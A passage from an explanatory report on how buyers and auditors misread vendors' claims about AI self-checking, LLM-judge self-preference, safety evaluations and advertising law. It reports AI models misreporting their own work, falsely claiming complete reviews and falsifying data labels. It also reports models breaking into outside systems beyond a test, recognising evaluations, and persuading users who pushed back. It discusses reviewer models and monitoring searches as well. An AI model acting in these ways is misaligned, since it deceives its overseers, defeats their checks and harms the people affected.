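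Microsoft gives no comparison at equal compute. Critique adds a second model's review and a rewrite, while the single-model version apparently got no comparable extra work. A fair test would give both the same amount of compute, as Huang and colleagues argued about self-correction. Microsoft could also have had a fresh copy of the drafting model review the draft, which would have shown how much of the gain came from a second look and how much from using another company's model. One reader, concerned about the environment, commented on the announcement to ask how many more tokens the feature uses. The answer would also help buyers judge whether a 2.58-point gain is worth the extra compute.

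### When the judge is also an author

Critique's scores depend on the judge, which was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Microsoft chose it because it was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper. Steel.dev, which tracks published DRACO results, estimates that the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, which is more than Critique's lead. Much of that shift should cancel out when the same judge grades both products, unless the judge favours one company's models.

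Researchers call a judge's tendency to overrate its own output self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on tasks where a program could establish the right verdict, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. They had 12 models judge each other's work and their own, then calculated:

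self-preference ratio = how often a judge passes its own failures ÷ how often it passes unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratio for six of the judges on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

| Judge | Programming | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
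| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. It made few mistakes, but they were concentrated in its verdicts on its own programs. The medical figures are less certain because no program can check whether a reply to a patient has the right tone. Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. Every judge in the table except GPT-5 was one of those five, which makes the other judges look less biased. Against that reference, GPT-5 overrated its own medical answers by about 4 points out of 100.

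A high ratio can have causes other than favouritism. A programmer who misunderstands a task will write code that fits the misunderstanding and then judge it correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this kind of explanation by comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats answers from models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed nearly 99 percent of the apparent self-preference on average. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of the 11 judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

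Whether a judge favoured its own work or repeated its own misunderstanding matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes little difference to a customer who receives a wrong answer. Hiding which model wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it can't correct a misunderstanding. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. When the researchers told judges which model had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8 percent instead of growing as expected. Judges favoured other models from their own family by about as much as they favoured themselves.

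Waiting for better models may not help either. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater ability didn't reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Recent models can misjudge their own work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An earlier round of the tests suggests how a model can come to overrate its work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures, which it had caused, as an important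 finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer that accepted Astra's account of the experiment would have misread the failures too.

The size of self-preference bias depends on the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models rating stories favoured their own family only slightly. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked one answer against a list. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

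It is hard to tell which way any such bias would have moved Critique's score. GPT-5.2 might favour a report that another GPT model drafted over one from Perplexity's Claude-based product. But Claude revised Microsoft's reports before GPT-5.2 saw them, which might reduce or reverse the advantage. A judge with no connection to the models that wrote or revised the reports would be better. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) used such a judge on the same 100 tasks. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the answers, Grok 4.6 combined them, and a DeepSeek model that wrote none of them did the grading.

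### Auto-review: a second model that approves risky actions

A reviewer can also check what an agent is about to do. OpenAI's programming agent Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and websites it can reach. Any action beyond those limits needs a person's approval or, with Auto-review switched on, another model's.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job than the main agent. It reads the proposed action and a shortened record of the conversation and the main agent's work. It doesn't see the main agent's private reasoning, so it may be less likely to adopt a bad argument from it. If the reviewer refuses an action, the main agent must find a genuinely safer approach or ask the user, and the work stops after several refusals in a row.

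A person who approves such requests all day may eventually click "yes" without reading them, so a model could well be the more attentive reviewer. But approval shows only that the reviewer considered the action acceptable, not that the agent's work is right. Auto-review also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so if Codex writes the wrong notice date into a file it has permission to edit, the edit won't trigger a review.

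OpenAI says the feature is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to deceive it. The company also recommends a well-designed sandbox and separate monitoring. The sandbox matters most because its limits hold even when both models are wrong about an action, provided the reviewer hasn't approved an exception.

### Whether the checker and the author fail together

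Being outside the author model is useful to the extent that the checker fails on different cases. Its accuracy in general can be a poor guide to this. Suppose the author misreads 100 of 1,000 contracts. Checker A also misreads 100, but at random, so on average only 10 of them are contracts that the author misread. Checker B misreads only 50, but all 50 are among the author's 100. If both misread a contract in the same way, they agree on the wrong date and the error gets through:

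errors left = author's errors × share of those errors that the checker repeats

Checker A misses 10 errors and checker B misses 50, although B judges 95 percent of contracts correctly and A only 90 percent. Checker A also disputes 90 correct dates, which someone then has to look up. If a seller advertised each checker's accuracy and number of false alarms, B would look better on both.

A program that compares dates character by character won't be confused by the layout that misled the model being checked, but it fails for other reasons, such as a date in an unexpected format. The solver in Amazon's product is just as different from the model being checked, but the models that translate for the solver read English and could misread the same clause, as could Correction's detector. A second general-purpose model has more in common with the model being checked, and models from different companies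 make many of the same mistakes.

OpenAI's launch figures for Astra may show the effect of failures shared by a model and its reviewer. When the models used a computer, automatic review removed about 80 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes but only 25 percent of Astra's. Perhaps Astra, the better model, had already stopped making the obvious mistakes, leaving those that a reviewer also tends to miss. But Astra's rates are so low that the difference could also be partly chance.

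A seller can measure the overlap between the author model's errors and the checker's by collecting mistakes the author model has made, mixing them with correct work and counting how many the checker catches. Planted mistakes are a poor substitute because they may be unlike the ones the author model makes. A checker will easily notice a deadline of 12 March that appears nowhere in the contract, but the author model was unlikely to write that date. It wrote 31 December because that date is in the contract, so the checker will find it there too and may accept it.

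## How do buyers and auditors misread these claims?

Most misreadings start from a true claim. A vendor describes what its product does or how it scored on a test, and the reader concludes something broader, which the vendor may never have stated. Among buyers, the best-documented cases involve lawyers, because some have had to explain to a judge why they cited decisions that don't exist. The GPT-6 Astra system card is a good starting point for auditors, because OpenAI warns against several of these mistakes alongside its own results.

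### An activity taken for a result

Many legal research products search a database of real cases and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Several vendors presented this process as a guarantee against made-up facts or cases. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, compares vendors' old and current web pages in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. CaseText, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because controls restricted it to reliable sources. The legal publisher vLex wrote that it drew on its own collection to ensure that its assistant referred only to real cases.

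Retrieval doesn't rule out hallucination, because a model can misstate a case it has just retrieved, just as it can misread a clause with the whole contract in its prompt. In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested leading legal AI tools and found that they sometimes hallucinated. Charlotin warns against quoting that study to criticise vendors today, because the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't tested the newest models, and the tools have become much better since. He uses the study mainly to mark the point after which vendors could no longer easily believe that retrieval had solved the problem.

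Charlotin found mixed evidence that vendors had promised hallucination-free products and then retreated, a pattern he had expected to be general. CourtAid, a small vendor, wrote in 2023 that it eliminated the potential for hallucination. The start-up UnlikelyAI was still advertising "hallucination-free" AI in mid-2025 and later dropped the phrase. But Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey ever made such a promise, and Harvey published a benchmark on hallucination in 2024. He found no such promise from Legora either, though the web archive holds few of its old pages. His survey covers only written marketing, and he thinks sales and training staff were probably more optimistic.

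Newer products can invite the same mistake. LawNext reports that LexisNexis has added "Shepard's Verify Trust Markers", which flag any citation in a draft that the software can't find in the company's sources. LexisNexis describes this as confirming that a cited authority "exists and is retrievable". Bob Ambrogi, who wrote the article, infers that the feature can't tell whether the authority supports the lawyer's point. If a brief cited a real decision on late notice for the opposite of its holding, the citation would presumably pass. Ambrogi still considers the check a meaningful safeguard, and it probably is, but the words "Verify" and "Trust" suggest a broader check. With agents, a buyer can't even assume that the checking happened, since agents in OverclaimBench falsely reported complete reviews.

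### A relative gain taken for an absolute level

One lawyer whom Charlotin quotes had hesitated to use AI because of stories about invented cases. The lawyer said the company behind Eve, a drafting program, gave the firm several presentations and assured its staff that there were safeguards "to minimize hallucinations". To "minimize" errors means to reduce them, but the rate of false citations could still be one in ten or one in ten thousand.

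On its website, the company wrote that minimising the risk was not enough, and described a feature called "Trust but Verify" that makes answers easier to check. The lawyer seems to have relied on the reassurance without checking the answers enough. But the account of the training sessions may be one-sided, because someone explaining false citations to a court has a reason to stress what the vendor promised.

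Relative figures are just as easy to misread when they are exact. OpenAI's Astra system card reports a test of office tasks that gave an agent many chances to do something the user didn't want, such as making a purchase or disclosing data. (The figures differ somewhat from those on the launch page.) OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the agent must stop and ask for approval. Customers get the policy by default.

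| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

As with automatic review, the safeguard had already prevented many of the older model's mistakes, so a buyer shouldn't expect the 82 percent reduction in their own office. The remaining rate is about one task in 33, which neither reduction shows. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower, but the test doesn't show by how much.

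A large relative gain can also be small in practice. In OpenAI's simulation of its own programming work, Astra halved the rate of serious flags, which meant about seven fewer per 10,000 tasks. A company that gives its agent 1,000 similar tasks a month would avoid less than one serious flag a month on average. That may still be a good reason to upgrade if one such incident could delete a customer's data.

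### An average taken for a bound

Gray Swan's attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5 percent of cases. OpenAI notes under the chart that this is an average over different kinds of harmful behaviour. Suppose there were ten kinds, and attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time with nine of them and 67 percent of the time with the tenth. The average would be 8.5 percent, but an attacker who knew about the tenth kind would use only that one and succeed 67 percent of the time.

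The office tasks show some of this variation. With the confirmation policy on, Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes was 3.0 percent. It disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.5 percent of the relevant cases and disrupted a service in 0.3 percent. A hospital would care more about the disclosure rate than the overall rate. The policy doesn't seem to have reduced disclosures, since the rate without it was 4.3 percent.

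OpenAI uses a stricter measure for jailbreaks spread over several turns. The attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. This comes closer to what a security team needs, but the result still covers only the attackers and number of attempts tested.

A high average can also reassure someone who uses a product many times. Charlotin remarks that a tool that is right 99.9 percent of the time may be good enough for most purposes. If a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

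1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 percent

A firm that files 200 such briefs a year should expect about six wrong citations. They probably won't be spread evenly. Leading cases usually appear many times in a model's training data and obscure ones rarely, so a lawyer working in an obscure field may face a much higher error rate than average and be less likely to notice the errors.

### One tested layer taken for the whole system

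In 2024, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. Further down the same page, the company said it wasn't promising perfection, only that the linked citations were real. The promise did not cover citations without a link, or what the assistant wrote about a case. But a lawyer quoted the page's opening paragraph to a US court and described it as an "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". According to Charlotin, the court fined him $3,500 and ordered him to inform the Bar.

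LexisNexis has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title and deleted the opening paragraph. The old wording still appears in the page's web address and in the Australian version. LexisNexis had always stated the limit of its headline promise, but only in the body text.

Auditors can make the same mistake with system cards, in either direction. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters it uses in its products, and says the tests measure "one layer of robustness". An auditor who mistook the model's refusal rate for the product's would underestimate the protection. The honesty tests left out the usual instructions against deception, so they could be closer to what customers get from a business that builds its own product on Astra without those instructions.

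Missing safeguards also make a serious incident harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

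A bank that uses Fable 5 for spreadsheets can't infer from this that its agent will do something similar in a fifth of its tasks. The task was a hacking exercise, and the institute ran it without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Fable 5. The bank also can't assume that the safeguards would have prevented all nine cases. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on.

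### Behaviour in a test taken for behaviour in use

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual, as a person might when an inspector is watching. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests, 50.6 percent of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting included a statement that the model was being tested. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, an older model.

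This could make the test results misleading, but they still have some value. Suppose a model states in half of its test runs that it is being tested, always behaves well in those runs, and behaves in the others as it would with customers. Its real rate of misbehaviour would then be about twice the reported rate. A buyer could accept that uncertainty for most purposes.

It is a bigger problem when the model recognizes an evaluation but doesn't write that down. If these cases brought the total share of affected runs to 95 percent, the real rate would be 20 times the reported one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

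OpenAI advises treating results affected by such reasoning much like the exam marks of a student who had seen the questions. It also acknowledges that flagging such reasoning with an LLM judge doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

More realistic tests help. To simulate programming work, OpenAI took real tasks from its staff, kept the earlier conversation and had the new model write the next turn. It then gave a judge model the simulated and real records and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so by this measure the simulation was quite realistic. But Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, while the mix of models that did the original work mentioned one in only 0.76 percent.

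An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error it was on the open internet. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test can therefore still do real damage, because that belief can be false.

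### No failure observed taken for no failure possible

If an auditor runs an agent 500 times and never sees it exceed its authority, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. This figure comes from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. A company that gives the agent 10,000 similar tasks could therefore see as many as 60 failures.

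A model that sometimes fails can pass every run of a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's test that more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra failed in 2 of 500 runs. If the true failure rate is 0.4 percent, an auditor who ran the same model another 500 times under the same conditions would report zero failures about 13 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but auditors often repeat a few scenarios many times. If 500 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the model tends to do the same thing each time in a given scenario, the test is closer to ten observations than to 500. With ten clean observations, the rate across new scenarios could be as high as 26 percent.

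A zero also applies only to the conditions of the test. In Apollo's data-labelling task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. Apollo did another 20,000 runs with an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels. By the rule of three, the rate with the explanation is below 0.015 percent, less than one-eleventh of the rate without it. A user who doesn't explain why accuracy matters would get the higher rate.

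The auditor also has to be able to see a failure when it happens. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three of the security-test incidents after an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while collecting material for outside reviewers. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

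Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July search, but we can infer fairly little from four recovered cases about how many unknown ones a search would catch. Even a method that finds only 47 percent of incidents would find all four about 5 percent of the time. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models' work, so it might share some of their blind spots.

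A safeguard's failure can go unnoticed in a similar way. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers*, a post on a personal security blog, notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk after discovering the gap. A filter raises no alarm about requests it fails to examine, so a log with few alerts is weak evidence that the filter works unless someone regularly tests it with requests it should block.

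### Why users stop checking

Vendors usually tell customers to check important output, but a customer who finds the output convincing may not. Several experiments suggest that the way an answer is written affects how convincing it is. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

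Neither experiment tested a model that visibly corrects itself. Seeing a correction could make people trust the final answer more, as many did with Reflection 70B, or it could remind them that the model makes mistakes. The finding about explanations is still a reason to be cautious with any product that displays its reasoning, because users may take that reasoning as evidence without reading it critically.

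Asking the model to defend its answer can make matters worse. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond its abilities did 23 percent worse than consultants who worked without it, according to BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm. Even GPT-4 users whom the researchers had warned about wrong answers didn't challenge its output.

MIT Sloan reports that researchers in a later study followed 72 BCG employees as they used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and logged all 4,339 prompts. Many employees pushed back by asking the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. The model often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says the replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes gave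 users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for.

In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) writes that GPT-4's arguments became more intense when users challenged its analysis. He puts the number of consultants at 244, perhaps because only some of them questioned the model closely enough for the researchers to study. A list of tactics can't show how many people the tactics persuaded. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current models may well respond differently.

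Even so, a buyer trying out a product that advertises self-checking may naturally ask "Are you sure?" and can easily mistake a long, confident justification for a check. Many users have also seen the opposite response. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes chatbots that immediately admit they were wrong and then make another mistake. In either case, the user learns how the model responds to pressure but still has to open the contract to find out when notice is due.

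Axios points out that checking AI output can take up the time the tool was supposed to save. It also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't validate the output, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A company that makes its staff responsible for checking, but never looks at what they missed, is likely to end up with staff who don't check either.

A reviewer who reads only the draft won't see what it leaves out. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI-written medical notes often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Similarly, a lawyer reading a fluent contract summary may spot a strange date but not the missing notice clause.

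### What outside reviewers and certificates cover

An outside review can correct many of these mistakes, but readers can misread the review too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the claim was right. A reader who stopped there might wrongly conclude that METR had confirmed the effectiveness of Anthropic's alignment training and monitoring.

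The reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that would not hold for more capable models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

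The terms of a review matter too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. METR received much more information for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was able to disclose these redactions, so readers at least know that they have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

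METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports critically, and a buyer who asks only whether the company has had an outside review would miss what METR found. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report from February 2026, says that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By November the reviewers agreed that this risk had been low in July, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

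The August risk report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may have helped Anthropic find weak arguments, but it isn't an outside review, because Claude was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is somewhat premature, because AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. They do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Her concern is loss of control over powerful AI. A narrow claim such as "no more than one contract summary in a thousand has a wrong date" is much easier to audit, if a vendor is willing to make it.

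Certificates usually cover something other than vendors' claims about self-correction. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, monitor how well they work and correct problems. An auditor from a certification body checks whether it does this for the activities listed in the certificate's scope.

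The standard sets no maximum error rate, and a certificate is not a test result for any model. A vendor could find that 2 percent of its contract summaries contain a wrong date, record the risk, decide it is acceptable and still qualify. The certificate gives a buyer some reason to believe that the vendor has a process for finding and handling such errors. The buyer can then ask for the vendor's error measurements, which a working process should have produced.

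### Questions that expose the misreadings

The answers to these questions would help a company that is considering a product to summarise its contracts.

| What the seller says | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "It checks every summary." | Of the summaries with a wrong date, how many does the check catch? How many right dates does it change? |
| "It makes half as many errors." | How many errors remain per 1,000 summaries, with the settings we would use? |
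| "It is 98 percent accurate." | What is the rate for the kind of contract on which it does worst, and how many of ours are like that? |
| "It passed our safety tests." | Which parts of the product were switched on, and which errors would all of them miss? |
| "It behaved well in testing." | How often did the model say that it was being tested, and what have you measured in customers' real work? |
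| "We found no failures." | How many independent cases did you examine, and how many known failures does your method detect? |
| "An independent body reviewed us." | What did the reviewers examine, what could you remove from their report, and did anyone measure the error rate? |

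## When is such a claim unlawful or safety-washing?

In the United States, a claim about a product is unlawful if it is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, or if the seller lacked good evidence for it when the advertisement ran. "Safety-washing" has no legal definition, but critics use it to mean presenting something as a contribution to safety when the evidence doesn't show that it is one. A seller who makes up an error rate for a date checker breaks the law even if the advertisement never mentions safety. A company can also safety-wash without making a claim that a regulator could disprove, for example by describing a more capable model as a safer one.

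### Evidence before the advertisement

The American rule comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. An objective claim is one that evidence could prove or disprove, such as "half as many wrong dates". The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the seller has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on it less if they knew the seller had none.

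A company that publishes this claim without measuring anything therefore breaks the rule even if a later test proves the claim true. But the FTC may consider that test when it decides whether to sue or how broad an order to seek.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing, and what experts consider reasonable. A date checker for hospital prescriptions would need more evidence than one for holiday plans. A vendor that writes that "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it. These requirements also apply to what an advertisement implies, if the customer's reading is reasonable.

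Claims about safety features need stronger evidence. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. A vendor that moves self-checking from the productivity section of its website to the safety section may therefore take on a heavier burden of proof. But the FTC's precedents concern products such as car brakes and dietary supplements, so it isn't clear how a court would treat "safety" as AI developers use the word.

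### Where puffery ends

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, meaning exaggeration so obvious that ordinary customers don't take it seriously. In its earlier statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it generally doesn't pursue such claims, but it described a case in which a company had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The FTC rejected the company's argument that this was puffery because, alongside the advertisement's other exaggerated claims, the phrase would help persuade customers that the antenna was better than others.

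OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" could be puffery or an objective claim. On its own it might be puffery, since few customers could say what would make one model the most aligned. But OpenAI published figures to support the description, and a customer could reasonably take it as a summary of them. Read that way, it is an objective comparison with every other model, and OpenAI's figures cover only a few. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work" is an objective claim because logs could prove or disprove it, and Anthropic could probably support it easily.

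If a claim isn't puffery, the FTC asks whether it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choice. The claim can be unlawful even if it didn't actually mislead anyone. If the seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim, so it would judge an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. Lawyers buying research software should arguably know that a real source can be cited for a point it doesn't support. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

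The FTC also looks at the whole advertisement, and warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. LexisNexis limited its "hallucination-free" promise further down the same page, which might not have been enough if a regulator had objected. A caveat in a two-hundred-page system card is even easier to miss than one on the launch page, because most customers will never open the card.

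### Pieces Technologies

The best-documented dispute over an advertised hallucination rate involves Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. In August 2023, the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 percent (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It credited several methods, including human supervision and "adversarial AI", which usually means using one model to find faults in another's output. It also said it "contractually guarantees" the low rate through a program called SafeRead.

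A rate just under 0.1 percent would mean almost 1,000 severe hallucinations in a million summaries. The company compared its rate with studies in which up to 10 percent of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors, but a full medical record has far more opportunities for error than a summary. A contractual guarantee isn't evidence of the rate either. It may give the hospital a remedy if the rate is higher, but somebody first has to find and count the errors.

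Pieces later advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000, a hundred times lower. The software may have improved that much, and the chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, had said in 2023 that it was on track for less than one in a million. However, by the rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support a rate below one in 100,000. Pieces had certainly produced that many, but it would also have needed a reliable way to check them all.

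In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time so that its software could summarise it. His office said in a press release that its investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", and that they may have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products.

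Pieces agreed to disclose accurately how reliable its products are and to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them. When it advertises a reliability figure, it must also explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that the agreement carries no financial penalty and lasts five years, though the state can end it after one year if the company asks.

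Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said deals only with how it reported hallucination rates and does not mention product safety. It also said there was no evidence that the public had ever been at risk, and that it had developed its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity because the industry had none.

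No court ruled on whether the advertised rate was true. Because "hallucination" has no common definition, such a rate is hard to disprove, but also less useful to a hospital. According to HIPAA Journal, Pieces used the word for any output that was incorrect or misleading, but the advertised rate counted only the severe ones. A hospital would need to know whether a wrong dose, a missing allergy and a wrong admission date all count as severe. The duty to explain the figure is therefore probably the most useful part of the settlement, and other vendors could explain their own figures without waiting for a regulator.

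### Workado

The FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98 percent accuracy across all kinds of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that Workado lacked evidence for this claim, and that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In testing, the model classified AI-generated text from outside academia with about 53 percent accuracy.

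Given 1,000 AI-written marketing articles, a tool with the advertised accuracy would identify about 980, but this one would identify about 530. The advertised figure may well have been right for academic essays. A contract checker tested on only one kind of agreement could likewise be less accurate on other kinds than its advertised figure suggests.

The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025), an article by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order required the evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters for AI products because a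 vendor that replaces its model every few months can't assume that an old accuracy figure still applies.

### The FTC in 2026

Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, lists the Workado case alongside those against DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv Technologies as recent action over claims about what AI can do. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer", IntelliVision facial recognition without racial or gender bias, and Evolv a weapons scanner. In Sayyed's view, these cases confirm that AI products aren't exempt from Section 5.

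Some lawyers think the FTC has since largely stopped bringing cases over the capabilities of AI products. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument and notes that the FTC set aside its own final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, which the agency has hardly ever done. But the Rytr complaint was about a tool that wrote product reviews with invented details, so setting the order aside tells us little about how the FTC would treat a false accuracy figure.

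In August 2026, the FTC also finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). The FTC therefore hasn't completely retreated from acting on false claims about AI services. The same principle would apply to a vendor that advertised a check on every summary but didn't run it.

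In July 2026 the FTC addressed a different kind of inaccuracy in a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and invited comments until the end of that month. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC quotes AI companies' own advertising to show that they have marketed their products as giving the best answer they can. The FTC would therefore consider it deceptive for a company to deliberately steer a model away from a correct answer to serve some other goal without clearly telling users.

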